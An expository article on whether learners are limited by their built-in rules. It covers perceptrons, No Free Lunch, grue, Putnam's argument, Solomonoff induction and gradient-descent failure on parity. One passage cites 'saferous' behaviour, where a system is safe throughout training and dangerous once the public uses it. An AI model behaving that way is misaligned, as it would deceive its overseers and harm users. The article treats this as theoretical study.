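# Whether learning systems can acquire only what their built-in learning rules allow, and what this means for general intelligence

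## What it means for a learner to be limited by its rules

A learning system is anything that changes its behavior because of what happens to it, such as a child picking up a language or a mail program that sorts messages better after a month of corrections. Every such system starts with some way of changing. The mail program, for example, runs an update procedure that its programmer wrote before the first message arrived. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and the philosophy of mind have long asked how far this starting point determines what the system can come to know or do. The answer bears on whether any machine or mind could have fully general intelligence.

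Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, observed that the idea of a learning machine can seem paradoxical. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they cannot change over time. Yet it seems they must change if the machine is to learn. Turing answered that the complete description does stay the same, and that learning changes only lesser rules with "an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States but did not explain the parallel. He presumably meant that statutes can change while the Constitution stays the same, although Article V provides a procedure for amending the Constitution itself.

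This is more than a verbal escape because of how a digital computer works. Its control unit never changes and takes instructions one after another from a store. But the instructions sit in the same kind of store as the data, so carrying out one instruction can overwrite another. Turing also described a machine built to act on any command as soon as it classes the command as well established. If the machine already holds that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says "Do your homework now", it starts the homework. Later it might infer a new command by induction, such as never to use a method when a quicker one is available. It would then work differently, even though its built-in rule about well-established commands had not changed.

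He wanted such a machine because it seemed quicker to write a "child programme" and educate it than to program an adult mind directly. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He did not expect to get the child right the first time. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, much as evolution does with mutations but faster. He left open whether to keep the child as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

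### The basic terms

A *learning rule* is the fixed procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience. A *learner* is a learning rule together with a starting state, so two copies of one program with different starting states count as different learners. A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of all answers, functions or behaviours it could end up with. *Generalization* is being right about cases that were not in the training data.

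Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple function and repeats this over several layers. Networks are usually trained by *gradient descent*, which measures the error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces it. For example, suppose a network has a single weight w and turns an input x into the output wx. If w is 1 and the correct output for x = 2 is 6, the network outputs 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. In Turing's terms, w has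 only ephemeral validity, while the instruction for changing it stays the same at every step.

*Expressivity* is the range of functions a system can compute under some setting of its adjustable parts, whether or not training finds that setting. A learner's hypothesis space can therefore be smaller than this range. *Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to one generalization rather than another that fits its data equally well. A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as a probability for each hypothesis, assigned before any data are seen.

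### A perceptron and a lookup table

The single-layer perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, is about the simplest learner with a limit that anyone can check by hand. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where the weights w₁ and w₂ and the number b are adjustable. It outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. On a graph, this amounts to drawing a straight line and answering 1 on one side of it. When the perceptron wrongly outputs 0, its learning rule raises b and the weight of every input that was 1; when it wrongly outputs 1, the rule lowers them. If a straight line can separate the cases that should get 1 from those that should get 0, this procedure always finds one, as the course notes *Perceptron Limitations* state.

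Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The last column shows what each case would require of the perceptron.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive. The last row requires it to be negative, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. On the graph paper, the two cases with answer 0 lie at opposite corners of a square, and the two with answer 1 lie at the other corners. The diagonals joining each pair cross, so no straight line can separate the pairs. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university course notes, gives both proofs and includes a run of the learning rule on these four cases. The perceptron made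 at least one mistake in each of 100 passes, and in each of the last ten it got all four cases wrong. More data could not have helped, because there are no other cases to learn from.

A perceptron can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, but this share falls sharply as inputs are added. *What Perceptrons Can Compute*, from the same course, gives 104 of 256 for three inputs, 1,882 of 65,536 for four, and about two in every hundred thousand for five.

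A single-layer perceptron cannot learn exclusive-or because its hypothesis space does not contain that function. Adding a second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, one unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (it checks whether x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least zero), and another outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1 (it checks whether −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 is at least zero). A unit in the second layer computes exclusive-or by outputting 1 only when both of those units do.

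A lookup table has the opposite problem. It stores each case with its correct answer, so with enough room it can represent any function, including exclusive-or, but it has no way to label a case it hasn't seen. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes a spam filter that compares each new message with all earlier spam, bins it if it finds a match, and otherwise sends it to the inbox. Someone chose the inbox as the default, and none of the stored messages support that choice. Memorizing can still be useful. The textbook chapter *Generalization* describes one student who has memorized every past exam paper and another who has learned the patterns and gets 90% of the answers right. The first student does better if the exam repeats old questions, but she may be unable to answer new ones, on which the second might still score 90%.

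With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible cases. Suppose the lookup table has stored a thousand of them. Among all the functions that agree with those thousand, exactly half answer yes on any given new case and half answer no, so the stored data give no reason to prefer either answer. The No Free Lunch theorem generalises this result. Averaged over all possible data distributions, every classification algorithm has the same error rate on points it has not seen (Mukund, 2021, *Theoretical foundations of ML*).

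What a preference buys can be put in numbers. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out a standard bound for a learner that picks a hypothesis h after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ error rate on the examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where P(h) is the prior probability of h. Suppose we want the last term to be no more than 0.1, with 95% confidence. If h has a prior of one in 1,024, about 500 examples are enough. If the prior spreads evenly over every possible function of 20 inputs, as the lookup table's indifference amounts to doing, the formula asks for about 36 million examples, some 35 times the number of distinct cases there are. This is only a guarantee, and a learner may do better than its guarantee, but with an even prior the counting argument leaves no reason to expect that it will.

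Wilson argues that a learner can keep a very large hypothesis space and still generalize, provided that it is biased toward some hypotheses over others and the bias suits the problem. A designer therefore does not have to narrow the space until the data can single out one hypothesis, at the risk of excluding the right one. Wilson fitted curves to data from three problems of varying complexity, using a polynomial of order 2, a polynomial of order 15, and a second polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grew with the order of each term. The penalized polynomial could still bend as much as the data required, but it used its higher-order terms only when the lower-order ones were not enough. It matched or beat the other two at every data set size.

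### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a learning system can acquire only what its learning rule allows can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often shift from one meaning to another.

(a) The learning rule, the starting state and the experience together fix what the system learns. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* in *Fortune*, said much the same of computers in general, that their conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program people feed into them. This is close to a truism. It holds even for a learning machine with the random element Turing recommended, if the random numbers count as part of its experience. It would be true whether a machine learned nothing or mastered every science, so it rules nothing out. It also doesn't mean that anyone can predict what the machine will do. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences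 of Automation*, warned that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers, and Turing expected a machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

(b) A given learning rule cannot acquire some useful things with feasible amounts of data and time. This claim is substantive, and it has to be checked case by case for a specific rule, task and budget. The perceptron is an extreme case because no budget would be enough. More often, the rule could succeed in principle but would need too much data or time. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. This proved nothing, and he was arguing against a different idea, that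 if human behaviour followed laws, observation would surely have revealed them. But his example illustrates the problem, because a program that short could be in the hypothesis space of many learners and still be hopeless to recover from examples.

(c) Every possible learning rule leaves some useful things out of reach. This claim is far stronger because it covers rules that nobody has written yet. Without the word "useful", it is easy to prove for any machine of finite size. The Manchester computer could store about 165,000 binary digits, so it had at most about 2 to the power 165,000 different states. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 yes-or-no functions of 20 binary inputs, so the machine could hold only a tiny fraction of them, whatever its learning rule. But nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so the proof does not show that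 anything useful is out of reach.

There is also an ambiguity in (c), which may mean either that every rule misses something, perhaps a different thing for each, or that all rules miss the same thing. The perceptron supports neither version, because a network with one more layer can learn the exclusive-or function that the perceptron misses. Neither version follows from (a), since what a rule allows might include everything anyone has a use for.

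### Where a limit can enter

One reason a learner may fail at a task is that it cannot represent the answer, as with the perceptron. General-purpose computers are much less limited in what they can represent. Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. This does not explain how a learner would acquire the right program.

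A second limit is what the learning rule can find. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what single-layer perceptrons can do. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, they knew that networks with more layers could get round many of these limits but doubted that anyone could train such networks. They had some reason for doubt. Multi-layer solutions existed, such as weights that solve exclusive-or, but *Breaking Through* reports that no automatic method could find them at the time, and that backpropagation, an efficient way of computing the gradient through many layers, made such networks trainable in practice only in 1986.

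A learner may also be able to represent and find the right answer, but settle on another that fits the data equally well. In this case the learner is limited by which answers it prefers. A lookup table is the case with no preference at all among answers that fit the data.

A learner that acts depends heavily on what it gets to try, because reward can strengthen only behaviour that has occurred. Reward also conveys little information. Turing observed that if a teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. Turing wanted a separate channel for instructions in some language. He also favoured a random element, partly because a systematic search may have to go through a huge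 number of possibilities that contain no solution.

Finally, a learner's limits depend on whether it can change the rule itself. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) points out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. The paper proposes a framework for extending the language automatically. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) goes further and treats the choice of a bias as a search through a space of biases, with a space of "meta-biases" above it. A system that modifies itself in this way can escape a bad starting language, but it still needs a procedure for choosing extensions, and that procedure has a bias too.

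## Why every learner needs assumptions it did not learn

A lookup table that stores a thousand cases provides no basis for answering yes rather than no on a case it has not stored. David Hume raised the same difficulty in 1748, when he asked what entitles us to expect that patterns in past experience will continue. Logic does not justify this expectation, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. We also cannot argue that such patterns will continue because they usually have before, since that argument assumes what it is supposed to justify.

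In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that past experience does not even settle which pattern is there to continue. A thing is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. As Neth (2022) recalls in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Goodman answered the objection that "green" is the simpler idea by arguing that simplicity depends on which words a language treats as basic. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version for AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition can be any that holds throughout a system's training and stops holding once the public uses it. Engineers who train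 a system on safe answers therefore also unintentionally train it on saferous ones.

Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in 1980. He argued that a program that relies only on consistency with its examples can never classify a case it has not seen. He called whatever else the program needs *bias*, and Gordon and desJardins later built on his definition.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, expressed the philosophers' worry as theorems. He scored learners only on cases outside their training data and counted all wrong answers as equally bad. Under these conditions, loosely speaking, any learning algorithm A beats any other algorithm B on as many target functions as B beats A. One of his examples compares cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts it best, with "anti-cross-validation",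 which chooses the method that predicts it worst.

### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues give a finite version of the No Free Lunch theorem that can be proved by counting. Suppose a function assigns one of k possible answers to each of n possible inputs, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of them. The other n − m inputs can each have any of the k answers, so k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. Fixing the answer for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that answer, whichever answer is fixed. Each possible answer is therefore given by exactly 1/k of the fitting functions. Whatever the learner guesses for that input is wrong for all the rest, and its data can't help it guess better because every fitting function would have produced the same data.

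In their example, the inputs and answers are both the numbers 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as the hours on a clock do at 12. The learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 and has to say what f(0) is. Most people would guess that f(x) = x and answer 0. But the cubic

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits just as well, because the product is zero at each of the three observed points. At x = 0 the product is −352, and adding 19 nineteen times brings this to 9, so the cubic gives f(0) = 9. In all, 19^16 functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and each of the nineteen possible answers at 0 has 19^15 of them.

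Restricting the learner to polynomials of degree three or less does not narrow down the value at x = 0. The polynomials that fit the data all have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where c is a whole number from 0 to 18. At x = 0 they give the remainder when 9c is divided by 19. As c varies, this remainder takes every value from 0 to 18 exactly once, so each possible answer comes from exactly one of these polynomials.

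The straight line belongs to a family of 361 functions, and so does the cubic, whose family is all functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each family contains exactly one function that fits the data. A statistician might trust the line more because there are 130,321 polynomials of degree up to three, and a member of a small family is less likely to fit several points by luck. But that reasoning supports the cubic equally when its family is also small. Ebtekar and colleagues chose the cubic's family after seeing the data, but they could have named it beforehand, and only a family's size matters in the standard theory. The theory can guarantee that a learner will not do much worse on new data than on its training data, or that it will be able to fit the training data in the first place, but not both. A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not solve the problem either, because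 they fit some simple functions very badly, such as the one that gives 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for the rest.

None of this contradicts the guarantees of statistics, such as the bound that Wilson sets out. Suppose someone picks one of the 19^19 functions at random and reveals its values at ten inputs. The chance that some straight line passes through all ten points is 361 in 19^10, or about one in 17 billion. The guarantee holds because a line almost never fits the ten points, so it almost never fits them and then fails on the others. But if a line does fit, the nine remaining values are still completely random. Wolpert concluded that even when an inflexible learner has a low error rate on a large training set, we cannot infer that its error on unseen cases is probably low.

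His claim that learners are equal depends on how mistakes are scored. Wolpert noted that with squared error, some learners are better than others before they see any data. If each whole number from 0 to 18 is equally likely, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. The advantage comes from guessing the middle of the range, which requires no observations.

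### Experience with earlier tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to a learner that tries to pick up its assumptions from earlier tasks, as people do when they trust straight lines partly because straight lines have served them well before. Suppose, generously, that a learner sees the whole of each task's function before the next task begins. If every possible function is given a number, the series of tasks is itself a function, from a task's place in the series to the number of the function that came up there, so the earlier proof covers it unchanged. After any number of tasks, each of the k^n functions comes next in equally many of the series that fit the tasks so far. For example, there are 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs. If a learner has met "and" a hundred times in a row, there are as many ways for the series to continue with exclusive-or as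 with "and" again.

The result also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day has one number, and only the creatures whose function maps that number to itself survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three numbers correctly. The next day's number is 0. If the original population contained every function in equal proportions, one survivor in nineteen gets it right, the same share as on the first day, so selection has not made the survivors any better at new numbers.

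In a real population, functions that simple circuits can compute, such as f(x) = x, would be much more common than others from the start, because molecules can arrange themselves into such circuits. Survivors of the first three days would then do better than chance on the fourth, provided the test suits these functions. The bias that helps them would come from physics and chemistry and be in place before selection begins.

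Engineers face the same limit when they try to train a bias into a system. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on sequences generated by random computer programs, hoping to make them good at predicting every kind of sequence. The networks did well on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training sequences cannot fully explain this, because they are compatible with any behavior on sequences the networks have not seen. Something in the networks, or in how they changed during training, must already have favored sensible continuations.

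### Real data are not uniform

The main reply to No Free Lunch is that the theorem averages over all possible functions, and the problems people meet are not a random sample of those. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs a piece of data. Very few strings of bits have a program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. For example, at most about one string in half a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. A data set drawn uniformly from all possible ones will therefore almost certainly contain no pattern for any learner to find.

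Real data sets contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks to compress the labels in a data set. If a network gives the correct label a high probability, a suitable code can record that label in a small fraction of a bit, so one can store the network and its corrections instead of the full list of labels. On most of the data tables they tried, and on two standard collections of small photographs, the network and corrections together took much less space than a plain list of the labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

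Goldblum and colleagues also trained networks designed for pictures on some of these tables, which covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, by treating each column as a pixel. Such networks are built to favor patterns among neighboring pixels that can recur anywhere in a picture, and tables have no such patterns. The networks still predicted well, and a bound based only on how compressible the trained networks were accounted for nearly all of their accuracy. The preference for simple answers also seems to exist before training. In the same study, GPT-2 language models with random weights wrote short sequences made from two symbols, and produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones.

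Many people have cited No Free Lunch as a reason why an expert must choose a specialized learner for every new problem. Goldblum and colleagues disagree, arguing that the choice can be automated. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. They calculate that, with 99% confidence, the chosen model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. But this guarantee limits only the gap between the two error rates. If the labels were random yes-or-no answers, the guarantee would still hold, but the chosen model would be wrong about half the time on both the held-back examples and new data.

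Goldblum and colleagues therefore concede the central point. They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that on random labels no classifier does appreciably better than guessing once the labels greatly outnumber the bits needed to describe the classifier. One learner can serve many different problems only if the problems share some structure and the learner is already biased towards it. The evidence that problems do share structure comes from data sets that people have already collected. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this is an argument from past success, so their own result about earlier tasks applies to it. They also ask what the simplicity of data is supposed to be measured against.

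Still, the assumption a learner needs can be very weak. Someone might think there is one chance in a million that the function on the numbers 0 to 18 is a straight line, and otherwise treat all functions as equally likely. After seeing three points on a line, she should put the chance of a line at only about one in 50,000. After ten, she should give odds of about 17,000 to 1 in favor of a line. But someone who starts out treating all functions as equally likely, with no extra weight on lines, will give each possible answer at an unseen point one chance in nineteen, whether she has seen ten points or eighteen.

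### Putnam's argument about unlimited data

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer program can start out taking every pattern a computer could generate slightly seriously and then wait for enough data to single out the right one. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates the argument for predictors that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and give a probability for each possible next bit. Putnam required an ideal predictor to be computable and to eventually learn to predict every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program can generate, but no predictor can meet both requirements.

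For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats it. The first bit is the one to which the predictor, before seeing any bits, gives a probability of one half or less (either bit will do in a tie). Each later bit is chosen in the same way, after running the predictor on all the bits before it. The sequence is computable because the predictor is itself a program, so another program can run it and choose each bit. Yet the predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

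Consider the rule "predict whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 on a tie".

| Bits so far | Which is more common | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table continues this way, so the rule gets every bit of the sequence 101010... wrong. A child could continue that sequence, and we could easily patch the rule to do so: if there are at least two bits and they have alternated so far, predict that they will keep alternating. But then the same construction produces 1001101010..., and the patched rule gets every bit of that sequence wrong.

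Putnam's result gives one version of the strong claim that every learning rule leaves something out of reach. Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, but no single sequence defeats them all. Another program can predict the sequence that defeats a given predictor by running that predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. For a sophisticated predictor, that sequence may be one that nobody would encounter except by trying to defeat it, so the result leaves open whether anything useful is out of reach.

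### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed that a predictor should combine the forecasts of all programs in a kind of weighted average. The method's main guarantee is easiest to state using *log loss*, a penalty for each bit equal to −log₂ of the probability the predictor had given to the bit that arrived. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. Over a whole sequence, the penalties add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to that sequence.

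Suppose we mix three predictors: "always 0" with weight 1/2, "always 1" with weight 1/4, and "alternate, starting with 1" with weight 1/4. The mixture averages their forecasts by weight. After each bit, it multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit, then rescales the weights to sum to one. On the sequence 101010..., the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. "Always 0" now has zero weight and the other two have equal weights, so the next bit, 0, adds another bit of loss. After that, only the alternating predictor has any weight, and there is no further loss. The total loss is 2 bits, which is −log₂ of 1/4, the alternating predictor's starting weight.

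The same limit holds for any mixture. The probability a mixture gives to a sequence is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities, so it is at least w times the probability given by a member with weight w. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that member's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence is. Compared with a member whose weight is 2^−100, the mixture has at most 100 extra bits of loss, even over a billion predictions.

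Solomonoff induction applies this to all programs. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of typing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Short programs therefore start with more weight than long ones, and many see in this a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used similar weights to define a measure of machine intelligence.)

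Putnam's argument implies that no computer could carry out such a prediction method. Some programs run forever without producing the next bit, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Sterkenburg examines the most serious attempt to get around this, by Leonid Levin. Levin's version includes programs that may never produce the next bit. A computer can then approximate the probability of a sequence from below, so more computing time never lowers the estimate. But predicting the next bit requires dividing one such probability by another, and the estimate of this ratio can move both up and down. It eventually converges, but there is no way to tell how close it is to the true value at any given moment. Getting a prediction therefore requires stopping the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and some computable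 sequence defeats it.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. If it must instead predict either 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which even Solomonoff's predictor is wrong every time. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

A further objection is that the length of a program depends on the language, or more exactly on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs it. Neth gives the example of a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But one could design a universal machine on which the first program is longer, and a Solomonoff predictor based on that machine might well predict a 1 next. This is another form of Goodman's problem.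 For any two universal machines, the complexity of a sequence differs by at most a fixed amount, because each machine can imitate the other using a translation program. But as Sterkenburg notes, for any particular sequence we can choose two machines that make the difference as large as we like.

Defenders of the approach often answer that Solomonoff predictors based on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations, which are the only versions anyone could run, do not always come to agree.

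Sterkenburg also doubts that a preference for simplicity explains why a Solomonoff predictor succeeds. The predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence because it gives some weight to every program. One can define the same predictors without mentioning short programs.

### The information vantage point

In September 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues offered a new answer to the problem of the reference machine. They ask which predictors a learner in a given position could obtain, instead of looking for an absolute standard of simplicity. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but anyone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. They call everything a learner can draw on in this way, including stored files, software and its own code, its *information vantage point*, or q. They define a form of Solomonoff induction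 that can look things up in q, and so favors programs that are short for a learner in that position.

Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival, whose code they call p. On any data x,

loss of the predictor − loss of the rival ≤ information about x that p adds to q + a constant.

The information term is the number of bits by which the predictor's loss on x would fall if it could consult p as well as q. A rival with next year's share prices written into its code could predict far better, but only because whoever wrote it already had the answers. A proof also shows that no short program can create such information, on average, even using random numbers. Therefore, nobody starting from the same knowledge can realistically build anything that predicts much better. If someone has a more suitable reference machine, an emulator for it can be added to q.

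Sterkenburg had published his criticism six months earlier, in March, so he was not responding to this theorem. One of his complaints was that approximating Solomonoff induction is a nearly empty goal. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time, so telling researchers to approximate the ideal is little more than telling them to consider as many hypotheses as possible. The vantage point does narrow what counts as an approximation, because a machine rigged to favor one method would have to be among the things the learner already has.

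His other main complaint still stands, because the new predictor is also uncomputable and any computable substitute loses the guarantee. Ebtekar and colleagues say that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some other predictor that takes about as long to run, and they leave open how best to trade data against computing time. They present their predictor as an ideal to compare real systems against. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that the ideal will predict well. If the data are coin tosses, no accessible predictor can expect to beat guessing, and the theorem holds even though nothing has been learned.

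The two sides agree that any learner that could actually exist needs assumptions it did not learn. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that every method that makes meaningful predictions starts with a bias from outside the data, and in their theory an engineer, not the learner, chooses the vantage point. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers should work out which biases their methods have and what kinds of data those biases suit. Until someone proves a comparable theorem for predictors with limited computing time, his advice seems the more useful of the two for anyone building a learner.

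### Learning eventually and learning in time

Charles Stone proved a theorem in 1977 that may seem to contradict much of this. It covers the nearest-neighbor method, which labels a new case by a majority vote among the stored examples most similar to it. Suppose the number of voters grows with the number of examples, but more slowly, so that 100 vote when there are 10,000 examples and 1,000 vote when there are a million. As the examples accumulate, the method's expected error rate approaches the lowest any method could achieve, whatever distribution the cases come from. Statisticians call this property *universal consistency*. It holds because the voters become more similar to the new case as their share of the examples shrinks, while their growing number averages out the noise.

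Stone did not need to assume anything about which distribution the cases come from because he assumed that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution. This is a precise form of the expectation that Hume said we could not justify. Putnam's sequences do not meet this condition, since each bit depends on the predictor's latest prediction.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee how fast a method's error will fall. Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no such guarantee can hold for every distribution. For any learning method, and any schedule of error rates that starts low enough and falls towards zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which perfect prediction is possible in principle but the method's expected error never falls below the schedule.

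Counting shows how this can happen. Suppose there are N equally likely cases and someone has fixed the correct label of each by tossing a coin. After n random examples, any particular case has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^n of not having come up yet. On the cases that have not come up, every method is wrong half the time on average. So its average error is at least half of that probability, and there must be some set of labels on which it does at least that badly. (Devroye's full result takes an infinite list of cases whose probabilities tail off slowly.)

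Averaged over every possible way of assigning yes-or-no answers to the input combinations, no learning method does better than a lookup table that guesses at random on new cases. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the average error is still at least 31% after half a million examples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.1 million. With 100 inputs, reaching 1% would take about 5 × 10^30 examples, which at a billion per second would take more than ten thousand times the age of the universe.

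## What a training rule can and cannot find

A learner can fail even when its data fully determine the answer, because its training rule never finds it. Neural networks are a clear example because they can represent almost any function. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided the layer has enough units. This result and its later extensions to other kinds of unit are known as the *universal approximation theorem*.

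The idea behind the universal approximation theorem is simple for a network with a single input. One unit can switch on at a chosen point, and a second unit with a negative weight can cancel it a little further along, so that together they produce a bump of any height. Enough narrow bumps side by side can approximate any continuous curve. But setting the heights requires knowing the curve already, and a learner doesn't know it. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them from examples or limit the number of units needed. With yes-or-no inputs, the same method can use a separate bump for every possible combination of inputs, which makes the network a lookup table.

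Functions that a computer can calculate quickly don't need such enormous networks. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that a network of size about T² can do whatever a program does in T steps. The number of examples needed to choose among networks of a given size is also manageable, because it is *polynomial* in that size, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of it. But finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Gradient descent often works, but it isn't guaranteed to.

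### Finding a hidden parity

The standard example of a failed search extends exclusive-or to many inputs. Someone secretly chooses a subset of n input bits. The correct output is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out from examples which subset was chosen. With 30 bits, there are 2^30 possible subsets, or about a billion.

A network can represent any of these functions with one hidden layer of 30 units. Let s be the number of 1s among the chosen bits, and let each hidden unit output the amount by which s exceeds a threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Then

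s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3) + ...

is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with ten such units per input bit, which is more than enough to represent every parity. The more input bits there were, the worse the networks did after a fixed number of training steps. At around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

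The explanation lies in the gradient. Suppose we write the answers as +1 and −1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the product of their answers averages to zero. With squared error, only one part of the gradient depends on the target h. For each weight, this part is the average over all inputs x of h(x)g(x), where g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes as that weight rises. The average measures how far g points in the direction of h. Since the 2^n parities behave like axes at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem applies, and the squares of g's components along all of them add up to the average of g(x)². A typical squared component is therefore only 1/2^n of that average. Adding up over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

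variance of the gradient across the possible targets ≤ G²/2^n,

where G² is an upper limit on the average of g(x)² summed over the weights.

With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. An average over N random examples has a sampling error of roughly G/√N, so detecting a signal that small takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. A larger or deeper network doesn't help unless G grows exponentially too.

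A tiny signal at each step does not quite prove that training fails, since small differences might add up. The formal results therefore assume a slight error in each gradient and show that training then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, caution that one such theorem holds only for certain worst-case patterns of error, but Abbe and Sandon had already proved a version with ordinary random noise.

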